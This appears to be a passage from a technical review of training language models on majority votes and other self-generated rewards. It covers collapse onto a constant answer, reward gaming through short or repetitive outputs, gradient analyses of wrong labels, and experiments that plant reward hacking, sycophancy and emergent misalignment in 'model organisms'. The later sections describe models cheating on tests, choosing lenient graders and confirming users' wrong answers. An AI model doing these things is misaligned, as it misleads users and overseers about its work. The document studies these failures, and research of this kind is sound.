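In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared training on majority votes with training on correct answers, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. They trained it on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2023, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder set that comes mainly from a website for competition training. For each update, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The learning algorithm, RLOO, is similar to GRPO, but it compares each reward with the average for the other solutions to the same problem and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They tested the model on three competition sets it had not trained on: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

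With the MATH and AIME training sets, training on majority votes roughly doubled the original model's average pass@1, matching training on correct answers to within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, the two copies of the model also improved at the same rate at first. The copy trained on votes then peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy the other copy eventually reached. Its accuracy then fell steeply, while the copy trained on correct answers kept improving slowly. Training on votes with MATH also led to collapse when it continued beyond two passes through the problems.

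When accuracy collapsed on DAPO, the majority-vote reward jumped, so training looked successful by that measure. The model's distance from its original version, measured by KL divergence, also jumped. A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the full reward, and this can be easier to learn than solving the problems.

At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps, so accuracy peaked about halfway through the first pass. The sharpening theorem describes repeated training on one question, so it doesn't cover this case, in which the model applied a tendency learned from earlier questions to questions it had never seen.

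He and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, the copy trained on majority votes at first matched or beat the copy trained on correct answers. Later, the vote-trained copy's majority-vote reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell, and fewer of its rewards agreed with the correct answers.

To check whether poor settings were to blame, they varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each parameter update, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the number of samples per question. Accuracy eventually declined with nearly every setting. Batch size and the number of samples strongly affected the timing of the decline, and in a later test with several models, taking 32 samples instead of 8 led to earlier collapse. This is consistent with the analysis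 of voting errors, in which extra votes make a label more consistent without making it more correct.

He and colleagues then combined the settings that had worked best and trained for longer, but the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that a model's initial knowledge, rather than engineering choices, determines when it collapses. They have strong evidence that tuning doesn't prevent collapse for this model and dataset, but their search also shows that tuning can delay it.

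### Changes on single questions

Only 3 of the 25 single-question runs by He and colleagues changed whether the model's answer was right. This helps explain how accuracy can rise without the model correcting many answers, but it is only indirect evidence about voting because the runs rewarded confidence.

The outcome depended mainly on whether the sample with the highest reward was right. That sample was usually right in the two runs that corrected a wrong answer, but it alternated between right and wrong in the run that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

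Strengthening an existing answer can still change pass@1 substantially. If a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of its samples, more often than any other answer, complete sharpening raises its accuracy on that question to 100%. If the right answer appears in 30% of samples and one wrong answer in 50%, complete sharpening lowers accuracy to zero. Average accuracy therefore rises at first if the model's most common answers are right often enough, even if few of them change.

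### Failures of five self-generated rewards

He et al. also compared voting with four rewards calculated from the model's own token probabilities. They tuned the settings for each reward separately and again trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Entropy in the table measures uncertainty, and these rewards favour low entropy.

| Reward | What scores well | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most common one | Gradual decline |
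| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities that are far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of all the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |

The probability reward favours short answers because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores about 0.00003. The model became more confident, but its answers became too short to contain adequate reasoning.

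Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length but rewards repetition. Suppose a solution has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. Adding 50 repeated tokens that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99 raises the average log-probability from −0.69 to −0.35. Trajectory-level entropy is such an average, and it led to repetition, although He and colleagues suggest that using an average log-probability would probably reduce the bias towards short answers.

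Voting and self-certainty held up best, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Voting compares only final answers, so the model can't raise its reward just by padding or shortening the text, but it can still raise it by making its final answers agree.

### What collapsed models write

After 1,200 steps of training on majority votes on DAPO problems, Shafayat and colleagues' model answered 1 to every question and wrote almost nothing like the step-by-step solutions it had produced before training. Its response to a problem about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. Its responses to other problems contained different fragments of text.

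A model can also keep reasoning correctly while its final answers become wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, when asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration, it correctly worked out that it needed 0.2 moles of sucrose at 342 grams per mole, or 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All the samples answered 0, so each earned the full reward.

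Both models would score close to zero on a test that grades only final answers, although the second could evidently still solve some problems. The majority vote counts only final answers, so the reward doesn't require them to follow from the reasoning. When a model gives the same answer to every problem, this is easy to spot by reading a few solutions, even without an answer key.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* also reports a run in which majority share rose while accuracy fell. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the 30 AIME 2025 test questions without their answers. Agreement approached 100%, but most of the majority-vote labels were wrong. Accuracy fell to zero, though only 0.8% of the model's samples were correct before training. These measurements don't show whether the model gave the same answer to every question or a different wrong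 answer to each.

### Small and easy sets of questions

He and colleagues tested the effect of data size by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO, from 32 to 16,384 questions. Every run had 600 steps of 32 questions, enough for 600 passes through the smallest subset and just over one through the largest. Training was stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 questions were the same in all three repetitions.

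Shafayat and colleagues offer an explanation for why more repetition is safer, based on their own stable runs on small test sets. With a few dozen questions, the model can quickly reach lock-in on each one, after which further training has almost no effect. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree, so training keeps pushing the model toward a general way of agreeing, such as always answering 1.

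He and colleagues similarly propose that small sets cause local memorisation and large sets cause a broad change in behaviour. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the original model after 600 steps was only 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. A twofold difference is fairly weak evidence for two distinct kinds of change, but the difference in collapse between small and large sets was consistent.

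There is no general safe number of questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on 919 AIME problems for ten passes (about 570 steps) without falling behind the copy trained on correct answers, but the AIME 2025 run collapsed with only 30 questions.

A model can also train stably without learning the right answers. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on test questions, once with majority votes and once with correct answers. The table shows pass@1 in percent.

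| Test set | Before training | Trained on votes | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| AMC | 33.1 | 52.3 | 82.6 |
| MATH-500 | 59.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |

The last column is an upper bound, because a model that trains on the answers to its own test can memorise them. Training on majority votes achieved about two thirds of the gain in that column on MATH-500, where the model started strongest, but only about a quarter on AIME 2024. On AIME 2024, the majority share rose much faster when the model trained on votes than when it trained on correct answers. Once the share reached its limit, at around step 125, accuracy levelled off too.

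Difficulty also matters in larger datasets. Shafayat and colleagues selected the easiest third of DAPO in two ways: by how often the original model was right, and by its majority share, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. With either selection, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for three passes without collapsing and reached an accuracy similar to that from training on the full dataset with correct answers. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model, also remained stable on these subsets, although it collapsed on the full dataset.

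Easy questions have more reliable majority votes, which probably helps prevent collapse. They also reduce how much the model is trained. The average reward on the easy subset quickly rose to about 0.9, so on many questions nearly all the samples already agreed, leaving little to reinforce. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that collapse could still occur with more training.

### Differences between models

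Some models are much less prone to collapse than others on the same questions. The table shows accuracy before and after plain TTRL for the five models in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers trained each model on the test questions for a fixed number of passes and scored the final version, not the best one.

| Model | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
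|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8 → collapse | 50.7 → 62.3 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4 → 3.3 | 63.5 → 70.9 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1 → 17.4 | 74.0 → 79.5 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0 → 15.2 | 73.2 → 77.9 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3 → collapse | 40.3 → 57.4 | 43.5 → collapse |

All five models improved on MATH-500, but only the 7B model and the mathematics model made substantial gains on the other two tests. The 3B Qwen model's final score on AIME 2025, 3.3%, is one question in 30, as it would be if the model had settled on one right answer and 29 wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, the 1.5B general model ended at 10.9%, close to the 10% expected from always choosing the same letter on ten-option questions. Starting accuracy alone doesn't explain these results, since Llama began above the 1.5B general model on MMLU-Pro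 and still collapsed.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar advantage for mathematical training when they tested models on questions outside the training set. They trained on 1,024 questions that the model had answered correctly in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. Excluding questions the model never solved should have made voting more reliable, but only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its gains, in both mathematics and science. The general Qwen models collapsed on science, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. Rewarding self-certainty instead of agreement caused collapse in every setting, including for the mathematics model.

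They also tested wrong labels that stayed fixed during training. For a chosen fraction of 2,048 questions, they replaced the correct answer with the model's own most common mistake. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama's performance suffered at 50%. Wrong labels alone don't necessarily cause collapse, at least when some correct ones remain. Labels that change as the model trains may be more harmful, and Shafayat and colleagues also found training more stable when they took all the votes in advance from the original model.

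Llama can gain from majority voting if it gets suitable training first, so its failure is not a fixed property of its architecture. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with full written-out reasoning before the majority-vote stage. The gains from voting were modest with this fine-tuning alone and much larger if the model had first trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not produce these gains, even after the training on mathematical text.

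Rahman and colleagues attribute the improvement to more faithful reasoning, meaning steps that support the final answer. A language-model judge found more such reasoning after the successful fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning on long solutions changes much else about a model, so the experiment doesn't isolate faithfulness as the cause. The fine-tuning data also included only solutions with correct final answers, so the model had already learned from outside information before it began to learn from its own votes.

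He et al. likewise found that fine-tuned models could train longer without collapsing. When models were trained with majority voting on DAPO, almost none of the rewards were correct by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards were correct throughout training. A fine-tuned version of Llama improved at first but eventually collapsed.

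Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from training on correct answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using the time to collapse as an efficient way to choose a model for reinforcement learning. The test needs an answer key, because they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, yet they describe it as needing no correct answers.

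### Limits of these comparisons

The paired runs show that majority-vote labels can cause collapse, because the copies trained on correct answers did not collapse under the same conditions. It is much less clear how often this would happen in commercial training. The largest model in these comparisons has 14 billion parameters, and most have between 1.5 and 8 billion. Stronger models generally took longer to collapse, so a much larger model might be stable on DAPO. But its developers would probably want to train it on harder questions, where its majority votes would again be less reliable.

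Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, with some from science and multiple-choice tests. All of these tasks have short answers that a program can compare, and agreement is the only source of reward in the runs. We can therefore learn little from them about open-ended writing, or about pipelines that combine a model's own judgements with software tests or human ratings. A run that is stable for 600 steps might also collapse later.

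The early match between the two copies is harder to interpret than the later collapse, because both can improve by learning to finish their solutions and state an answer clearly, which doesn't require accurate labels. He et al. saw test scores rise even after training on 32 questions whose majority votes were almost all wrong.

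## Gradient measurements of how much wrong labels matter

Training on majority votes can produce most of the improvement that training on correct answers does, even when the majority answer is usually wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collected six published comparisons in which models were tested on different questions from those they were trained on. Voting recovered 55% to 100% of the gain from correct answers, and about 80% on average. In the paper's own run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was right on only 34% of the first batch of questions. After 20 steps, single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 points for a copy trained on correct answers.

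Their explanation is that each training update combines many questions, so a wrong label matters mainly if its error pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as the errors on other questions.

### How errors combine in one update

For each response, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to make the response more likely. The update adds up these gradients, weighted by the advantages:

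$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i, \qquad g_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij}|x_i)$$

$B$ is the number of questions in the batch, $n$ is the number of responses per question, and $A_{ij}$ is the advantage of response $j$ to question $i$. In the restaurant example, labelling 96 as correct instead of 108 reverses all eight advantages, so it also reverses $g_i$ for that question.

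If the majority answer is right, votes and correct answers give the same $g_i$, so the two updates differ only because of questions with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues call the errors on these questions incoherent if their directions are unrelated and coherent if they all point the same way. If 100 such errors have equal size, their sum is about 10 times as long as one error when they are incoherent and 100 times as long when they are coherent.

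### Comparing updates from votes and correct answers

To find out which kind majority voting produces, Wilson and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question and stored a compressed gradient for each (65,536 numbers instead of billions). They could then reweight these gradients to calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses.

They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two updates based on correct answers have a cosine well below 1 if they come from different questions, because most of each gradient is specific to its question. The researchers therefore split the questions into two random halves and measured three cosines between the halves: votes with correct answers ($X$), correct answers with correct answers ($Y$), and votes with votes ($Z$). The corrected cosine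 is

$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

The corrected value estimates how closely the two updates would agree if the batch were unlimited. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, $X$ is only 0.360, but $Y$ is 0.371 and $Z$ is 0.352, so the corrected value is about 1. It can be slightly above 1 by chance.

| Model before training | Correct answers with correct answers | Votes with correct answers | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
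|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

On all five models, the average update from votes points in the same direction as the average update from correct answers, within the precision of the data. However, a cosine near 1 can still allow a sizable angle. The lower end of the interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 0.921, corresponds to 23 degrees. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the interval excludes angles above about 9 degrees.

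The comparison also leaves out questions on which every response earns the same reward under the correct answer, since these contribute nothing to the correct-answer update. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 questions, nearly all of which the model never got right. Majority voting still trains on such questions. Including them left the corrected cosine at 0.985, with a wide interval, but increased the vote update from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the correct-answer update. The part of the vote update pointing in other directions grew from 0.43 to 0.75 times that length. A real batch is therefore noisier than the main comparison suggests.

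Some of the agreement may come from formatting. Both rewards give 0 to a response if the program can't extract its final answer, and this happened with a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's first responses.

### The effect on the mislabelled question

A wrong label has little effect even on its own question. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. In a batch of 64 or 128, the other questions' gradients therefore cause most of the change in the model's output on that question. The question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of that change on the two Qwen3 models, and 0.83% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

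These percentages understate the effect because the measure grows with the square of the change. A share of 1% corresponds to a change about a tenth as large as the whole. The share is also much larger in small batches, at 3% to 30% for a batch of eight.

The first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 questions with a wrong majority and at least one correct response. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the vote update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of them. They also split the update's alignment with each question's correct-answer gradient into the part from other questions and the part from the mislabelled question itself. The other questions contributed 0.075 on average, almost the same as with correct labels (0.074), and the mislabelled question contributed 0.007. These figures apply to a very small step from the starting model, so they don't show that training eventually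 corrected 82% of the answers.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

The update from votes can be weaker than the update from correct answers, or it can point elsewhere. Wilson and colleagues separate the two effects by writing

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{correct}} + E_\perp$$

The shrinkage $\beta$ is the fraction of the correct-answer update that voting fails to deliver (it has nothing to do with the penalty constant $\beta$ in earlier formulas). $E_\perp$ is the part at right angles to the correct-answer update. Its relative length, $R_\perp = \|E_\perp\| / \|G_{\text{correct}}\|$, is the misdirection. Shrinkage below 1 acts roughly like a smaller training step, but misdirection changes what the model learns. It obeys

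$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of questions with a wrong majority, and $B$ is the number of questions in the batch.
- $s_e$ is the typical length of the error on one mislabelled question, counting only the part at right angles to the correct-answer update.
- $s_g$ is the typical length of one question's correct-answer gradient.
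- $\rho_e$ is the average alignment between the errors on different questions, where 0 means unrelated directions.
- $\rho_g$ is the same average for the correct-answer gradients.

Suppose half the labels are wrong, $s_e$ equals $s_g$, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. If the errors are incoherent ($\rho_e = 0$), misdirection is 0.29 with 256 questions and 0.15 with 1,024, and it keeps falling towards zero as the batch grows. If the errors are as well aligned as the correct gradients ($\rho_e = 0.02$), misdirection is 0.54 with 256 questions and 0.51 with 1,024, and it cannot fall below 0.5 at any batch size.

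The measured alignments are close to the first case. For Qwen3-4B-Base at the start of training, the correct-answer gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The errors from voting had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about as low as those from a random reward. This seems plausible for mathematics, where the model may make unrelated mistakes on different questions, such as leaving out an appetizer in one and dropping a minus sign in another.

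### Random errors and errors with a common rule

Wilson and colleagues then tested whether the pattern of errors matters more than their number. They took the correct-answer rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and reversed a fixed share of them, either at random or by a rule. For every question, the rule reversed the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, so the rewards favoured short wrong answers over long right ones throughout the batch.

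| Share of rewards reversed | Corrected cosine, random | Corrected cosine, common rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Randomly reversing labels left the update's direction intact, although the estimate at 30% wrong labels was too noisy for a reliable interval. With the common rule, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one by the time 30% of labels were wrong. A negative cosine requires shrinkage above 1, so the rule reversed the useful part of the update as well as adding a perpendicular component.

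If each reward flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value changes from $r$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. Subtracting the group average removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times what it would be with correct rewards. At a 30% error rate, the expected update still points in the right direction but is 40% of its normal size, and at 50% it is zero.

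Majority voting gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of these responses because of the "lucky hits" that Zuo and colleagues described. Its corrected cosine of 0.997 is therefore good evidence about mild, scattered errors. The measurements are less informative about voting on questions where most samples agree on the same mistake.

Rewards that favour one kind of response on every question did slightly worse. A learned reward model scored 0.982, and a length-adjusted version of self-certainty scored 0.969. The reward model's errors were highly coherent, so coherence alone doesn't determine the damage. The damage also depends on how large the errors are and whether they oppose the useful part of the update.

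Training runs show a similar but less clear pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base to add and subtract decimals, using a program that sometimes gave wrong rewards. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly affected final accuracy. When the program accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models learned to write code and invent its output. When it accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy only levelled off early, because a model can include that word and still do the arithmetic.

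The error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In another test, the program rejected nearly every correct answer at first because it accepted none written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. These errors come from a faulty checking program rather than majority votes, so the experiment supports the general idea about coherent errors but does not test whether it holds for voting.

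Random errors can also do harm. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) measured losses when 20% to 30% of the annotations were wrong, and found no safe threshold. An update that points the right way on average can still be too weak or too noisy for a particular model.

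### Small training sets and lock-in

Because a model uses the same parameters for every question, training can also correct its answers to questions outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues trained a model on majority votes for 20 steps, then checked the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training data. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66 (20%), compared with about 7% expected from resampling alone. Only 3 of the 68 majority answers that were originally right became wrong.

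He and colleagues saw similar gains when they trained a model on 32 questions whose majority votes were almost all wrong. They had chosen questions on which the same wrong answer made up more than 40% of the original model's answers. One or two labels were right in a few early steps, and none were right after step 100. The model settled on wrong answers to its training questions, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. Training on the 40 AMC questions themselves also raised accuracy on both tests without collapse.

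A model can lock into wrong answers on its training questions while improving elsewhere. When it trains on only one question, no other gradients can outweigh a wrong label. With a small set, the model sees the same questions on every pass, so the errors on each can add up even if they are unrelated to errors on other questions. Training on several questions together doesn't undo lock-in, which never reversed in Hwang and colleagues' shared runs. Wilson and colleagues drew 256 questions per step from a set of 29,000 and trained for 26 steps, less than a quarter of one pass, so their model had little opportunity to lock into an answer through repetition.

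It is harder to see why small sets avoid collapse. If errors cancel across questions, more questions should make training safer, but in He and colleagues' runs, only the small sets were stable. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a simple model of $N$ questions, each with two possible answers. Let $z_i$ measure how strongly the model prefers one answer to question $i$. It changes at the rate

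$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2 \langle F \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $F$ is the average push of a vote towards the currently favoured answer, $\langle F \rangle$ is its average over all questions, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a parameter that shifts every answer the same way. The first term settles each question separately, and it gets slower as $N$ grows because each question comes up less often. The second term starts near zero if the preferences are balanced, but while most questions are undecided, any chance imbalance grows. More questions give it more time to grow before the individual answers settle.

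In one simulated setting, the threshold was about 536 questions. Above it, every question ended with the same answer, and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Ding then trained a small Transformer on majority votes to decide which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. The model never collapsed when it was designed so that no parameter could push all answers the same way. Adding such a parameter back caused collapse, and almost every run failed when that parameter was strong enough.

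This is direct evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse under majority voting, at least in a small network with two answers. Ding did not test pretrained language models, and forecasts based on the starting network were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. The result is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' measurements, because errors that are incoherent at the start could become coherent later. Those measurements stop at step 20, but most known collapses came after hundreds of steps.

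### How the two runs drift apart

Over those 20 steps, the angle between the voting update and the correct-answer update fell from 22 to 14 degrees, and at step 20 voting delivered 98% of the correct-answer update. The run with correct answers still ended ahead on MATH-500. Its accuracy with a majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 84.5%, while the run with votes reached only 77.2%. Much of the gain was sharpening, since voting achieved about 90% of the gain in single-sample accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy.

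Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly close the gap, so random noise within each update is probably not the main cause. Small errors may instead accumulate across updates. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the correct-answer gradients. The sum of the errors grew slightly faster than it would have if their directions had been unrelated. Wilson and colleagues therefore describe the equivalence as local, meaning that it holds for single updates but does not guarantee that two long runs reach the same result.

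They also found that votes need to come from the current model. At step 20, labels from the original model were almost as accurate as new votes (33% versus 35% correct), but produced only 63% of the correct-answer update. This seems to conflict with the longer runs of Shafayat and colleagues, in which votes taken in advance made training more stable. Fixed labels may teach the model less per step but also give it less opportunity to raise its reward by changing the labels.

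Wilson and colleagues predict that majority voting will fail when the same misconception affects a model's answers to many questions. If a model believes a common medical myth, for example, training on its wrong majority answers to related questions could strengthen that belief. Sycophancy could cause a similar problem, since the habit of agreeing with the user can affect almost any answer.

No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction directly. The experiment that reversed rewards by length used an artificial rule and measured only gradients, Egashira and colleagues used a faulty checker, and Ding used a small network with a built-in shared direction. A direct test would train a language model on majority votes for questions that share a real misconception, measure whether the errors align, and compare the result with training on correct answers.

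## Experiments on models trained to misbehave

To find out whether self-training strengthens a fault such as sycophancy, researchers need a model in which the fault is common and easy to measure. They can make one by deliberately training a model to have the fault. They call the result a model organism, after the species that biologists study to learn about human biology.

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, introduced four faults into seven open models, then trained each model on its own answers. Reward hacking and broad misbehaviour became less common in most runs, but sycophancy fell in only a quarter of them. The reasons for these results are much less clear.

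### How the experiments work

Each run has three phases. Africa and Mani first fine-tune a model on examples of a fault, and discard the run if the model doesn't learn it. The model then answers a fresh set of prompts, and one of seven methods turns its answers into training data. Finally, they train the model on this data and measure the fault again. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B learned to cheat on about 76% of test tasks. It then wrote three answers to each of 500 new prompts, and a program selected the answer to each prompt with the highest average log-probability per token to use in the final training.

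They planted these four faults:

- Reward hacking: the models learned from examples of cheating on small tasks. The test has 24 tasks, which offer chances to write code that only passes the given tests, or to choose the most lenient grader.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Here the models learned to give risky financial advice, then answered 56 open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o judged the answers.
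- Spurious correlation: the models learned to rate restaurant reviews from examples in which mentions of "ambiance" went with good ratings. The test reviews reverse this pattern.
- Sycophancy: in about 20 arithmetic problems, a user proposes the right answer and the model confirms it. In the test, the user proposes a wrong answer, for example that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14 (it is 7).

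Africa and Mani call all seven methods consistency training, because each encourages a model to agree with itself in some way.

| Method | What the model trains on | Chooses among several answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three answers, averaged per token | Yes |
| Diverse decoding | One of three answers, written with different sampling procedures and ranked by a separate small model | Yes |
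| Multi-view consistency | An answer that agrees with the model's answer in another format, according to GPT-4o-mini | No, but it discards some prompts |
| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its own draft | No |
| Self-rewarding | One answer, with the model's own score from 0 to 5 in front | No |
| BCT (bias-augmented consistency training) | Its answer to a neutral prompt, as the target for the same prompt with a misleading cue | No |
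| ACT (activation consistency training) | The same pairs of prompts, matching internal activations instead of answers | No |

None of these methods is a plain majority vote. Multi-view consistency comes closest because it requires answers to agree, but it doesn't count votes. The self-rewarding method differs from methods that use a self-judge to pick the best answer, because it generates only one answer and trains on it even if the score is zero. The experiments are therefore evidence about training on self-generated data in general, and only indirectly about TTRL.

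### Which faults grew and which shrank

The five smaller models have 7 to 20 billion parameters, and Africa and Mani repeated each experiment on them with five random seeds. They used one seed for each of the two 70B models. The main text reports 602 runs, but the appendix tables add up to 682. The main text's total seems to include 80 runs for ACT and BCT combined, while the tables list 80 for each.

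The table shows how often each fault became less common. The last two columns are subsets of the runs in the column before them.

| Fault | Average starting rate | Runs with a reduction, all methods | Without ACT and BCT | 70B models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 111 of 175 (63%) | 72 of 135 (53%) | 0 of 10 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 115 of 160 (72%) | 77 of 120 (64%) | 10 of 10 |
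| Spurious correlation | 40% | 86 of 173 (50%) | 66 of 133 (50%) | 9 of 10 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 43 of 174 (25%) | 34 of 134 (25%) | 4 of 10 |

The headline result for reward hacking, unlike the one for sycophancy, depends heavily on ACT and BCT. Without those two methods, reward hacking fell in barely more than half of the runs.

If training had no systematic effect, a result as lopsided as the one for sycophancy would be extremely unlikely (p < 10⁻¹⁰). However, that calculation treats all 174 runs as independent, even though many share a model and a seed. It also counts runs with no change as failures to reduce the fault, so sycophancy didn't necessarily increase in the 75% of runs where it didn't fall. Some models probably started close to 100% and had little room to increase.

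The changes varied a lot in size between methods. The next table gives the average change in percentage points for the smaller models. Its first two rows are comparison methods, which Africa and Mani ran on only four of the models.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unselected answer | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Best answer by an outside reward model | −6.2 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
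| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Results vary widely around most of these averages. The standard deviation for self-refinement's effect on sycophancy is 16.8 points, more than twice the average change. Africa and Mani also give the effect of diverse decoding on reward hacking as −21.5 points in one passage, apparently because that average includes the 70B models. After they corrected for testing 28 combinations of method and fault, only six results remained significant. Five were for ACT or BCT, and the sixth was the increase in sycophancy under self-confidence.

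The large reductions from ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models. Their average scores on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, were 28% and 26%, where guessing would give 25%. Models trained with the other methods scored about 52%. A model that has lost most of its abilities may stop cheating simply because it can no longer do the tasks. (The capability figures need some caution too, since another table in the appendix has Mistral-7B scoring at chance level across all its runs, which doesn't fit these averages.)

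For emergent misalignment, the reductions from the other five methods were small and came mostly from borderline answers. GPT-4o rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and ratings below 30 counted as misaligned. In a recheck of 75 runs, the average reduction was 1.6 points with a cut-off of 20 and 6.7 points with a cut-off of 40. Misalignment fell in at least 96% of those runs at every cut-off, far more often than in the main results. Africa and Mani don't explain the difference.

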